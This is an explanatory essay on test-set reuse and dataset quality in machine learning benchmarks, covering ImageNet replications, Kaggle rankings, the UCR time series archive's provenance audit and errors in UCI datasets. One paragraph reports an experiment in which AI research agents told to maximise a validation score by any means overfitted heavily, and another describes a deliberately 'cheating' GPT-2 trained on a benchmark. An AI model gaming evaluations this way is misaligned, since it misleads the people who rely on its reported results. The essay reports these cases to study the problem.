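The best-known test of what happens when a research community keeps reusing the same test set came from image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection used for the original. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period as the original, and asked paid online workers to check them using nearly the same instructions. They then tested models from a decade of research on the new sets.

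Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives five of the ImageNet results in per cent.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
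| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

The drop could have three causes. The models might have adapted to the old test images, the new images might be different in kind, or the new sample might be unlucky. With 10,000 images, bad luck accounts for about one point at most. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, so if adaptation caused the drop, they should have lost more. They actually lost less. On ImageNet, a straight line describes the results well:

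new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A gain of 10 points on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about 11 on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so the same gain corresponded to about 17 points.

Scores are also sensitive to the choice of images. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of workers had selected each photograph as an example of its class, then built three versions of the new ImageNet test set with average shares of 73%, 85% and 93%. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for the first version, 3.2 points lower for the second and 2.1 points higher for the third. All three contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, so small differences in how people select images can produce a drop as large as the one in the main experiment.

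This is strong evidence that a decade of progress did not consist of fitting the test images. It doesn't rule out that reuse inflated all the models' scores by the same amount, since the order and the slope would then look the same. Recht and colleagues note that detecting this would take a new test set drawn from exactly the same distribution as the old one.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

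Kaggle contests can be used to check for overfitting, because the organisers usually divide the test cases at random between the public ranking and the private one that decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and private scores of submissions to 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. If competitors had overfitted the public cases, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

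Thirty-four of these contests scored submissions by plain accuracy. In most of them, public and private accuracy differed by less than two percentage points on average, and either was about equally likely to be higher. Roelofs and colleagues found slightly more overfitting among the top 10% of submissions, but the effect was typically less than one point. One contest received more than 35,000 submissions without a large gap between public and private accuracy.

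Five contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the cases at random. The other four had very little test data. One had a public test set of 90 cases, two had private test sets of 100 and 209, and the last had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as clear examples of overfitting, partly because small samples also produce large gaps by chance. They suggest using at least about 10,000 test cases as protection.

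Individual competitors can still overfit to the public ranking. In a 2014 contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants, Lubos Motl's team led the public ranking but finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally rise together over a contest, though both vary considerably.

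### Why rankings held while scores fell

A harder test set lowers every model's score but need not change their order. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier with skill s has an accuracy of

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, classifiers with skills of 1 and 2 have accuracies of 76% and 92%. Raising μ to 0.5 reduces these to 64% and 86%. The better classifier stays ahead and loses fewer points, as in the ImageNet results. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as one way the pattern could arise.

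Classifiers also tend to fail on the same cases. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) examined 66 ImageNet models and counted how often two models were both right or both wrong about an image. This happened 85% of the time, compared with an average of 62% if their mistakes had been independent. All the models classified the same 28% of the images correctly and the same 5% incorrectly.

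Overfitting is slower when models make similar mistakes. If a test set happens to contain many easy images, all the models score higher and none gets far ahead by chance. Mania and colleagues calculated that the standard bound allows researchers to test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 images with every score accurate to within one percentage point. Accounting for similarity between models raised this number about fourfold, and a stronger assumption about how models share mistakes raised it to around 100 million.

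Another explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. A researcher who makes ten yes-or-no design decisions ends up with one of 1,024 methods that could have been listed in advance, so the bound for fixed classifiers applies with k = 1,024, even if test scores guided every decision. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this idea with AI agents that do machine learning research. One agent searched for a good model using scores on a validation set (cases held back for making such choices). A fresh agent then tried to match the result using the training data and a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Across eight datasets, the fresh agents largely succeeded.

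In a second experiment, agents learned only whether each submission improved on the best so far, as in a one-bit version of the Ladder. They did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. Bertran and colleagues also gave some agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. These agents overfitted heavily, and fresh agents couldn't reproduce their gains from short prompts. This makes the explanation more convincing, because it shows that short prompts did not preserve every high score.

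In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt contrasts these results with Goodhart's law, which the book describes as a warning against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement. Researchers competed on ImageNet for years. A model's accuracy on ImageNet was a poor prediction of its accuracy on new images, but the ranking of models stayed mostly the same.

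### Whether this carries over to small archive datasets

ImageNet has 50,000 test images, while Beef has 30 test series and even StarLightCurves has fewer than the 10,000 that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. Two equally accurate classifiers that agree on 85% of cases, like the ImageNet models, would typically differ by chance by about 0.2 percentage points on 50,000 cases and about seven points on 30. Similarity between classifiers reduces the chance difference on Beef too, but not nearly enough to make a single comparison reliable.

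Leading time series classifiers may also be less alike than the ImageNet models, most of which were convolutional networks. HC2's four modules, for example, make different mistakes. This is not a concern for HC2's lead over 1-NN DTW, which averages over 13 points. The leaders are much closer together, and even on ImageNet the order near the top changed when the models were tested on new images. NASNet moved from fourth place to first, after trailing the original leader by only 0.4 points.

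An average over 112 datasets is more precise than a score on one. If designers choose a single setting for the whole archive by its average accuracy, lucky and unlucky test cases mostly cancel out. ROCKET is less likely to heavily overfit individual test cases because its default kernel lengths are a choice of this kind and its design is short enough to describe in a few sentences. The errors don't cancel if researchers choose settings separately for each dataset by its test score, because every choice pushes the average up.

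### Choosing when to stop training by test accuracy

Some deep learning papers seem to use test data to choose which version of a neural network to keep. A network passes through the training data many times, and its accuracy on new cases can rise and fall from one pass, or epoch, to the next. Researchers should choose the version using training or validation data. Middlehurst and colleagues complain that researchers in time series classification tend to keep the version with the highest test accuracy, even in papers at highly selective venues, and call this "obviously biased". They name no papers and give no count, so their complaint doesn't show how common the practice is.

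Suppose 20 versions of one network have the same expected accuracy and, for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the test cases. By a rough calculation, the luckiest version would score seven or eight percentage points above its expected accuracy on Beef, and about half a point above it on StarLightCurves.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of test-set tuning directly. They used two image-related benchmarks and three language tasks, with eight neural networks for each. They trained every network on 30 random splits of the data, with 30 random combinations of settings per split, for a total of 36,000 trained models. They then compared the combination that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set.

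| Benchmark | Average inflation, in percentage points | Networks that gain places if only they tune on the test set | Networks that gain places if all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (artificial signals) | 0.7 to 1.6 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE (language) | 1.3 to 2.8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC (language) | 1.0 to 1.6 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA (language) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

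When every network was tuned on the test set, scores rose by similar amounts and the same network won each time. Only two pairs changed places, and the networks in each pair had been within 0.3 points of each other. When one network was tuned on the test set and its rivals were not, 18 of the 40 networks moved up. On RTE, for instance, BERT rose from fifth to third. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparing test-tuned results with each other can be reasonable if researchers disclose what they did, but comparing them with properly tuned results is unfair.

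The unfair comparison is more relevant to the UCR archive. ROCKET sets its penalty by cross-validation on the training data, and HIVE-COTE estimates the accuracy of its modules the same way. A network whose designers chose the epoch by test accuracy would have an advantage over both. On MNIST-1D, the benchmark closest to time series, that advantage was at least as large as HC2's 0.7-point lead over MR-Hydra. It could be larger still on the archive's smallest test sets. Fregonara and colleagues tried only 30 random combinations per split, and a researcher who adjusts settings after each result might overfit more.

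### When the datasets themselves are the sample

None of these replications tests whether an archive's problems are representative. Recht and colleagues collected new images for the same classes, and Kaggle's private cases come from the same contest as its public ones. To estimate how an algorithm would do on other problems, researchers have to treat each dataset as a single observation, so the sample size is 112 or 128, no matter how many test cases each dataset has.

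With so few observations, ordinary development can make an algorithm look better than its rivals by chance. Suppose a designer tries 100 variants of an algorithm, each exactly as good as an existing rival and so equally likely to win or lose on any new dataset. If the variants' results are independent, the luckiest will win on about 69 of 112 datasets, more than the 67 wins the sign test requires for significance. Real variants of one algorithm resemble one another, which reduces the effect, but researchers rarely report how many they tried.

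More test cases would not help here, because the luck comes from which problems the archive contains. Designers can protect themselves by developing on some datasets and testing on others, as ROCKET's designers did. Even then, they knew from earlier papers which kinds of method did well on the datasets they held back. The 30 datasets added in 2024 were a better test, since 11 of them were completely new to the archive. But 30 datasets were too few to settle whether HC2's lead over MR-Hydra had come from fitting to the archive.

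### Pretraining on the archive

Large pretrained models make it harder to know what counts as new data. Mononito Goswami and colleagues pretrained MOMENT, a general-purpose time series model released in 2024, partly on the UCR and UEA archives. They used only the training splits and kept the test splits for evaluation. During pretraining, MOMENT learned by filling in hidden stretches of each series, so it saw no class labels.

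This precaution keeps the original test cases out of MOMENT's pretraining data, but that data still includes series from the same sensors and classes. The model's score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on an unfamiliar problem. A classifier such as ROCKET also learns from a dataset's training split, but it is trained from scratch on each dataset.

Resampling makes the comparison worse because it moves some of the original training cases, which MOMENT saw in pretraining, into the test set. On BeetleFly, MOMENT would have seen about half the test cases in an average resample. Researchers who want to average over many splits would need to redraw only the training set, or use datasets outside the pretraining collection.

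A stricter precaution is to leave whole datasets out of pretraining. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar design. The researchers built a "cheating" model by training GPT-2, an early language model, on the public benchmark HELM Lite. In one version, they trained it on nine of the benchmark's scenarios and tested it on the tenth. A model that has only memorised answers should do well on the nine and poorly on the tenth.

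Developers could pretrain two copies of a time series model, one with a group of related UCR datasets and one without, and compare their accuracy on that group. The difference would measure how much the model gained from pretraining on those datasets. They would have to leave out the whole group because several UCR datasets come from the same recordings, so pretraining on one would also expose the model to recordings used in the others.

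## Whether the UCR tasks resemble real problems

An algorithm can score well on a dataset without overfitting and still have no practical use if nobody needs its predictions. The UCR dataset PigAirwayPressure contains airway pressure recordings from a study of bleeding, but its task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced each recording. A surgeon would already know the patient's identity and would want to know whether the patient is bleeding.

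### Ranking algorithms and predicting usefulness

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to separate better algorithms from worse ones. A task can serve this purpose even if its label is arbitrary, but it must be hard enough that algorithms get different scores, have enough test cases that the differences aren't due to luck, and rank the algorithms in an order that holds elsewhere. Dau and colleagues list 12 of the 85 older UCR datasets on which at least one algorithm reached 100%, so these datasets are now of little use for separating the best algorithms.

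Practitioners can use a benchmark task to estimate how well an algorithm will work on their own problem only if the task resembles a real one. Someone must need the predictions, the data must look as it would in use, and the test cases must differ from the training cases in the way future cases will. For example, a classifier meant for new patients must be tested on patients who are not in the training set.

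In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to AI in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They accept that benchmarks are useful, but argue that a finite set of particular tasks can't represent a general ability such as "visual understanding".

### The 2026 provenance audit

Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all 128 UCR datasets to their sources. For each one they recorded what the source study was meant to predict, how the archive's label relates to that, whether the series runs over time, and whether the test set is independent of the training set.

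AI agents did most of the reading. One agent followed the archive's links, read the source publication and drafted a record with quotations for the decisive claims. A second agent read the same references before seeing the draft, then checked it. Two more agents derived the verdicts again from the records, and another reconciled their answers. Swelam and colleagues settled the disputed verdicts and any that the reconciling agent was unsure about. They didn't have to decide verdicts on which the agents confidently agreed, so an error shared by all the agents could have survived. The records are public, so other researchers can check them.

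The audit counts a task as artificial if the source study posed no real prediction problem, or if the archive's label differs from what the study set out to predict. By this standard, 52 of the 128 tasks are artificial. Five of them belong to two of the categories below.

| Origin of the label | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute of the recording | 13 | ItalyPowerDemand: electricity demand in October to March, or in April to September |
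| The identity of the source | 14 | CinCECGTorso: which of four people produced a heart recording |
| A task that replaced the original | 13 | HouseTwenty: electricity use of a whole house, or of two appliances |
| Data staged or simulated to demonstrate a method | 17 | ShapeletSim: which of two shapes is hidden in noise |

Of the 76 real tasks, 38 use data recorded over time. The other 38 use values ordered by something else, such as wavelength or position along the outline of a leaf.

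A task that is artificial in this sense may still be useful. Three datasets of gestures made with a game controller count as artificial because the original researchers wanted to identify the user, while the archive's task is to recognise the gesture. But gesture recognition is also a real problem. Swelam and colleagues acknowledge that a derived label doesn't by itself make a task invalid. Their count of artificial datasets may also be too low, because they treat four datasets with undocumented origins as real.

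The audit found problems with the train/test split in 41 datasets, and couldn't check another 65 because the necessary information was missing. Of the 76 real tasks, 17 have a problem, 53 are unclear, and only six have a split that the audit could confirm was sound. One of those six, EthanolLevel, consists of spectra, which leaves five with data recorded over time. Three of those five are channels of the same gesture recordings.

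In 2018, Dau and colleagues had already answered complaints about poor provenance with "mea culpa". Keogh had started the archive as a small project for his own laboratory and didn't expect it to become so important. For the 2018 release, the curators required either a published paper or a detailed description from the donor. This improved the documentation but didn't keep out artificial tasks. Of the 11 new datasets that Dau and colleagues describe at length, the audit counts eight as artificial. Good documentation may even raise the number of tasks counted as artificial, since it lets an auditor see that a label has changed.

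As of early December 2026, the curators don't seem to have replied to the audit, so their 2018 answers are the closest thing to a defence.

### Pigs and replica guns

The pig study monitored vital signs before and after an injury that caused bleeding. Dau and colleagues made three datasets from it, one each for airway pressure, arterial pressure and central venous pressure. Each training set contains the first 2,000 points of each pig's "before" recording and the first 2,000 of its "after" recording. Each test set contains the next two stretches of 2,000 points from each recording. Each dataset has 104 training series and 208 test series.

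A pig's healthy and bleeding recordings belong to the same class, so a good classifier has to ignore the difference that the study was designed to detect. The curators valued the task because it has many classes with few examples of each, the examples within a class differ, and the series aren't aligned. These are reasonable ways to make a task hard, but they are unrelated to detecting a haemorrhage.

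The train/test split is weak even for identifying individual pigs. The same animals have to appear in both sets, but here the test series are also later parts of the same recordings. A classifier could therefore recognise how a sensor sat that day rather than the pig. To rule this out, researchers would have to record the pigs again on another day.

GunPoint shows how convenience influenced the archive. Dau and colleagues call the complaint that their datasets don't reflect real problems "somewhat warranted". They explain that Keogh had no access to a brain scanner, but he had a camera and an inexpensive flatbed scanner, which he could use to make datasets from gestures, leaves and faces. He also favoured his own interests, such as insects and stars. The archive accepted any dataset that people offered, but offers were rare, and most researchers the curators asked for data didn't share it.

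Ratanamahatana and Keogh made GunPoint in 2003 by filming two actors, a man and a woman. In 2018 the curators filmed them again and combined the old and new recordings into three more datasets. In GunPointOldVersusYoung, the task is to tell the 2018 recordings from the 2003 ones, so a classifier might detect that the actors have aged or that the camera has changed. In GunPointMaleVersusFemale, each class contains only one person, so the results can't show whether a classifier has learned to recognise sex or just these two individuals.

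The curators also used GunPoint to defend z-normalising the series, which critics had questioned. The absolute height of the hand would help a classifier a little on the existing recordings, but it would mislead the classifier if the camera later zoomed in or an actor wore higher heels, so normalising makes this test more realistic. Dau and colleagues concede that normalising is a mistake for some problems, though they think these are very rare, and they supplied raw data for the 2018 additions where they could. Some of the exceptions may be in medicine, where the absolute level of a patient's blood pressure matters to a doctor.

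### Duplicates and shared recordings

In 17 of the 41 UCR datasets with split problems, at least one test series is identical to a training series. A classifier can label such a series correctly by memorizing the training copy. Swelam and colleagues ran MiniROCKET on these datasets and on three UEA datasets with the same problem, scoring the duplicated test series separately from the rest. The overall accuracies below are calculated from their figures.

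| Dataset | Test series duplicated in training | Accuracy on duplicates | Accuracy on the rest | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-SF (UEA) | 45.7% | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.827 |
| PowerCons | 37.2% | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Crop | 16.4% | 0.992 | 0.722 | 0.766 |
| Worms | 13.0% | 1.000 | 0.701 | 0.740 |
| ElectricDevices | 2.7% | 0.365 | 0.752 | 0.742 |

The PowerCons task is to tell whether a record of electricity use comes from the warm or the cold season. More than a third of the test series are duplicates, but MiniROCKET got only one of the other 113 wrong, so the duplicates hardly affect its score. In Crop, where each series follows one satellite pixel over a season, the duplicates raise the score by more than four percentage points. In PEMS-SF, a set of road traffic measurements, they raise it by almost 15.

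Memorization may not explain all of these differences, because the duplicated series might have been easy to classify anyway. Swelam and colleagues therefore also removed the duplicates from the training sets and retrained MiniROCKET. Its accuracy fell on several datasets, which is better evidence that the duplicates had inflated it.

In ElectricDevices, 54 groups of identical series carry conflicting labels, so no classifier can label every copy correctly. Most of these series just record a device switching on and off, so two households could easily produce the same one. Duplicates make up less than 1% of the test series in nine of the 17 datasets, including one of 1,690 in FaceAll. The audit's count of 41 therefore includes datasets whose scores duplicates hardly affect.

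The other 24 datasets have no exact copies but share people, objects or recordings between the training and test sets. All 200 heartbeats in ECG200 come from one recording of one patient. In Wafer, a dataset from semiconductor manufacturing, six sensor readings from the same wafer count as separate cases. Swelam and colleagues matched these to the original files and found 690 wafers in both sets. Every training case has another reading from its wafer in the test set, so the score doesn't measure how well a classifier would do on new wafers.

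In the Yoga dataset, where the task is to tell two actors apart in video frames, every training frame has a near-duplicate in the test set that a search for exact copies would miss. The median distance between these pairs is 2.09, compared with 23.8 for random pairs.

Datasets can also share recordings, because the curators often made several univariate datasets from one multivariate recording. CricketX, CricketY and CricketZ, for example, use the three axes of the same hand movements. One channel is a fair test of a univariate classifier, but an archive-wide average counts the three as separate problems, so an algorithm that suits those recordings gets credit three times. Significance tests also treat the three results as independent.

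### Aligned series and the order of time

Keogh, writing with Hu and Chen, criticised his own UCR archive for assuming that someone has already cut out each pattern, aligned it and trimmed it to a standard length. Dau and colleagues repeat an example from cricket, where the classes are 12 hand signals that umpires make. For perhaps 99% of a match, the umpire isn't signalling, so a practical system would need a thirteenth class for "not a sign". Dau and colleagues added series of varying length in 2018, but a person or program still decided where each series in the archive should start and end.

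If patterns always occur at the same position, a classifier can treat each time point as an ordinary column in a table. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025), in *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, tested how often this approach is enough. They randomly reordered the time points of each dataset in the same way for every series, so the third value of every series might move to the first position. This leaves Euclidean distances between series unchanged but destroys shapes such as peaks and slopes.

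They ran MiniROCKET and a classifier based on Catch22 features on the original and shuffled versions of 112 datasets, five times each. They counted a dataset as unaffected if accuracy on the shuffled version was at least as high as on the original, or lower by no more than the sum of the two standard deviations. By this rule, 38 datasets (34%) were unaffected for MiniROCKET and 36 (32%) for Catch22.

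The rule can miss the effect of shuffling on small, noisy datasets. If accuracy varied by four points from run to run on both the original and shuffled data, a drop of eight points would still count as no effect. For each classifier, average accuracy was at least as high after shuffling on only 12 datasets. A third is therefore a rough estimate of the share of UCR tasks that don't depend much on time order, and the order may still have been informative on some of them.

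In *Back to Basics*, Dhariyal, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023) compared four ordinary tabular classifiers with ROCKET, MiniROCKET and MultiROCKET on 109 univariate datasets. The best tabular classifier did at least as well as the best of the ROCKET family on 19% of the datasets. It was less than ten percentage points behind on another 31%, and at least ten points behind on the remaining half. On 25 multivariate datasets, the shares were 28%, 28% and 44%.

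These figures are somewhat generous to the tabular methods. Dhariyal and colleagues compared the best of four tabular classifiers with the best of three time series classifiers, choosing each by its test accuracy. Ten points is also a wide margin, given that HC2 leads 1-NN DTW by 13.5 points. Random forest, the best tabular method on average, had a mean accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.86 for MultiROCKET.

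The tabular methods did best on spectra. EthanolLevel, the dataset on counterfeit spirits that Bagnall's group split by bottle, is one of the few in the UCR archive with a real purpose and a confirmed split. Linear discriminant analysis, the simple method that Hand had defended, scored 91% on it, and MultiROCKET scored 62%. A classifier's average score over the archive would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing one for this task.

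In response to their findings, Zhang and colleagues created UCR Augmented, a version of the archive that adds a random stretch of smooth noise to both ends of every series. If 20 points are added to each 100-point series, one series might get 13 at the start and seven at the end, and another might get four and 16. The patterns no longer line up across series, so a classifier has to find them.

The experiment tested seven classifiers on series lengthened by 10% to 50%. All seven became significantly less accurate even at 10%. Rotation Forest, which ignores time order, fell to last place, significantly behind all the others. CIF, which measures the same intervals in every series, also dropped sharply. The shapelet classifier STC, which searches for a pattern wherever it occurs, lost the least accuracy, and MiniROCKET's lead over it was no longer significant. HC2's DrCIF module and QUANT also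 rely on fixed intervals and might lose accuracy for the same reason, but the experiment didn't include them.

The experiment shows that the ranking depends on alignment, but not that the new ranking is the right one for practical use. A spectrometer always reports the same wavelength in the same position, so misaligning its output makes the task less realistic and penalises methods for using information that a real user would have. For data from a sensor that someone wears all day, UCR Augmented is probably closer to reality than the original archive.

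### Whether artificial tasks rank algorithms correctly

An artificial task could still rank algorithms correctly. A classifier that copes well with noise and misalignment may do so whether identifying a pig or detecting a haemorrhage. Image classifier designs kept their ImageNet ranking on ImageNot, where the labels are noisy, although the gaps between them were large.

As a rough check, the table combines the audit's verdicts with the accuracies that Dhariyal and colleagues published for 103 of their datasets.

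| Classifier | Mean accuracy, 42 artificial tasks | Mean accuracy, 61 real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET | 0.920 | 0.825 |
| MiniROCKET | 0.918 | 0.812 |
| ROCKET | 0.904 | 0.813 |
| Random forest | 0.752 | 0.719 |

MultiROCKET comes first and random forest last on both kinds of task. But the artificial tasks exaggerate MultiROCKET's advantage over random forest, which is 16.8 points on them and 10.6 on the real ones. Its lead over MiniROCKET nearly disappears on the artificial tasks, perhaps because many of them are so easy that both methods score close to 100%.

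MiniROCKET has a higher mean accuracy than ROCKET on the artificial tasks only because of PigAirwayPressure, where it scored 88% and ROCKET scored 9%. Without that dataset, ROCKET has the higher mean accuracy, both on the artificial tasks and on all the remaining datasets together. One task that nobody needs to solve therefore determines which method has the higher mean. Comparing the methods by mean rank would reduce its influence.

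The two groups of tasks also differ in domain, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of artificial labels. A better comparison would keep the same recordings and change only the label. The archive already contains one example, made from muscle signals of five people gripping objects. The original task was to identify the type of grip, and the curators added datasets for identifying the person and the person's sex. MultiROCKET was the most accurate of the ROCKET family on all three. MiniROCKET was nine points more accurate than ROCKET on the type of grip but two points less accurate on both of the added tasks. All three datasets have the same people in the training and test sets, so even the grip results may not hold for new users.

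Researchers could do the same with the pigs by labeling each stretch as before or after the injury, putting different pigs in the training and test sets, and checking whether the classifiers rank in the same order as on the identification task.

A stronger experiment would score classifiers on perhaps 30 practical problems from outside the archive, using cases that arrived after training. Researchers would then measure how well the classifiers' ranking on the archive's artificial tasks predicts their ranking on these problems, and do the same for an equal number of the archive's real tasks from similar domains. If both sets of tasks predict the ranking equally well, artificial labels do little harm to the archive as a way of ranking algorithms, though they would still make the archive a poor guide to the accuracy a user should expect.

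### The same problem in anomaly detection

The curators of the UCR archive have similarly criticized other people's benchmarks for anomaly detection, the task of finding unusual stretches in a time series, such as those caused by a machine fault. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the field's most popular datasets, from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a collection called OMNI. They argued that much of the apparent progress on these datasets might not be real.

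Many of the problems were trivial. Wu and Keogh solved 316 of the 367 series in the Yahoo benchmark (86%) with a single line of code. For 193 of those, the code only had to flag any point where the series jumped by more than some fixed amount. They used the answers to find the best settings for each series, so the line of code isn't a working detector. But it shows that these anomalies are so obvious that finding them is poor evidence of a complicated neural network's value.

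Wu and Keogh also found wrong or doubtful labels. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. They found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a large protest. An algorithm that detected those events would have been marked down for false positives. In some NASA series, more than half of the test data is one long anomaly. In the Yahoo data, many anomalies come near the end of the series, so an algorithm that always flags the last point has a good chance of success.

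Wu and Keogh concluded that no score on these anomaly detection datasets could show that an algorithm was useful, because decades-old methods could probably match a score of 0.9 and a perfect score would require matching wrong labels. The case against the UCR classification archive is weaker. The ROCKET family beats simple tabular methods by ten points or more on half of its datasets, so easy tasks don't fully explain the progress there.

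Wu and Keogh urged researchers to abandon the old datasets and offered a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive. Each test series has exactly one anomaly, which the algorithm must locate, and its score is the share of series it gets right. Wu and Keogh wrote to hundreds of research groups asking for data but received none. They confirmed some anomalies with a second recording, for example by checking a subtle change in a pulse signal against a heart recording made at the same time. They created others, in one case by replacing a step in a record of someone's right footsteps with a step from the person's weaker left foot.

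After Wu and Keogh offered their replacement, the survey *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) still found most popular datasets unsuitable, for much the same reasons. Some researchers have since moved to TSB-AD, a benchmark that Liu and Paparrizos released in 2024 with corrected labels. *PaAno* (2026), which introduces a detector and tests it on TSB-AD, lists the limit of one anomaly per series among the unrealistic assumptions of earlier benchmarks. Wu and Keogh had chosen that limit to make scores easy to interpret.

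Papadopoulos, Simitsis and Pedersen (2026) point out in *MCAD* that most benchmarks for data with several channels ignore anomalies that involve more than one channel at once. They offer a program that generates such anomalies.

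## Errors in UCI data and the curated collections that followed

Most of the UCR archive's weaknesses are in its tasks and splits. Some popular UCI datasets also contain errors in the measurements or documentation, and researchers overlooked a few of these for decades. How much an error matters depends on how someone uses the data.

### Faults in four popular datasets

The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 customers of a German bank, and the task is to classify each as a good or bad credit risk. Longjohn and colleagues report that UCI's documentation mixes up or misdescribes the categories of eight variables, and that all three codes for housing are wrong.

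| Housing | Correct code | Code in UCI's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Lives rent-free | 1 | 3 |
| Rents | 2 | 1 |
| Owns | 3 | 2 |

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) page describes "severe errors in the coding information" of the older German credit file. An analyst who trusts that file's documentation will mistake renters for owners. The statistician Ulrike Grömping worked out the correct codes from earlier papers on the data and donated a corrected version in 2019.

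These errors barely affect accuracy. A decision tree that separates code 2 from codes 1 and 3 makes the same predictions whatever the codes mean. But the errors invalidate conclusions about which customers are risky and about fairness. One variable combines sex with marital status, and single men have the same code as women who aren't single, so nobody can recover a customer's sex from it. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) uses sex as a sensitive attribute when measuring fairness in German Credit, but the two groups it compares can't be men and women.

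Some copies of Iris contain wrong measurements. Longjohn and colleagues compare the original data with two of them. One gives flower 90 a petal length of 5 cm instead of 4, and the other has wrong values for flowers 35 and 38. The errors in the second copy barely affect classification, because those two flowers belong to a species with much shorter petals than the others. Flower 90 belongs to a species whose petals are usually shorter than those of its closest relative, and the extra centimetre makes it look like that relative. One additional mistake on a test set of 50 flowers lowers accuracy by two percentage points, which is more than the 0.3-point gap Holte found on Iris between a one-attribute rule and a full decision tree.

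The Pima Indians diabetes dataset, one of the ten in Hand's comparison, records eight attributes for 768 women. It uses zero for missing values, with no note of this in the data file. Insulin is zero for 374 of the women and body mass index for 11, which is impossible in a living person. Treating the zeros as measurements gives an average insulin level of about 80, while the average of the real measurements is about 156. A decision tree can separate the zeros from the rest with one test, but a linear classifier can't, so the error may give some methods an advantage.

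The Pima dataset also raises a question of consent. The historian Joanna Radin traced the data to a long-running medical study of members of the Gila River Indian Community in Arizona, and argued in 2017 that it had become alienated from the people it describes. They had taken part in research on diabetes, but their data was then used for decades to test unrelated algorithms.

Adult has a different fault, which is its choice of prediction target. The task is to predict from 1994 US census survey data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Only about 11% of the women in the file did, compared with 30% of the men, so a rule that always predicts the lower income is right for 89% of the women and 70% of the men. A lower threshold would change both figures and the gap between them.

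*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) calls the $50,000 income threshold arbitrary and cites *Retiring Adult* (Ding and colleagues, 2021) for the finding that accuracy and fairness are both very sensitive to it. A method that seems fair at $50,000 may not at $30,000. Ding and colleagues built replacement datasets from newer census surveys, covering several years and every US state. They added tasks on subjects such as employment and health, so researchers would not have to rely on one income threshold.

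### Why the mistakes persist

Websites copy datasets from one another. OpenML, a platform for sharing datasets and experiments, has a copy of UCI's German Credit data, Hofmann's *German Credit dataset* (1994), which lists UCI as its source. The website DataHub copied its version, Hofmann's *German Credit data* (1994), from OpenML. A correction at UCI doesn't change either copy.

A single evaluation can also include several copies of the same dataset. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of UniPredict, a language model for tables, tested it on 169 Kaggle datasets that included several versions of Pima. An average over those datasets counts the same women more than once.

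Documentation is hard to repair once the people who collected the data have moved on. Grömping needed several German-language sources to reconstruct a code table for loans made between 1973 and 1975, and she still could not recover everything. For example, the credit amounts were transformed in a way that nobody has identified.

Researchers also keep using flawed datasets to compare their results with earlier ones. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which studies the reliability of fair classifiers, includes the old Adult data because it is a de facto benchmark. It also adds three tasks from the replacement data because the old data has known problems. This is a reasonable compromise for one project, but it gives the next one another reason to include the old data.

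### What a repository can fix

Longjohn and colleagues want repositories to do more than store files. A repository can give each dataset a permanent identifier, assign a new version number whenever a file changes, and name a contact for questions. It can also refuse a dataset whose donor doesn't explain every column. Version numbers would have exposed the differing copies of Iris, and complete column descriptions might have prevented researchers from predicting the wrong column of the BUPA liver data.

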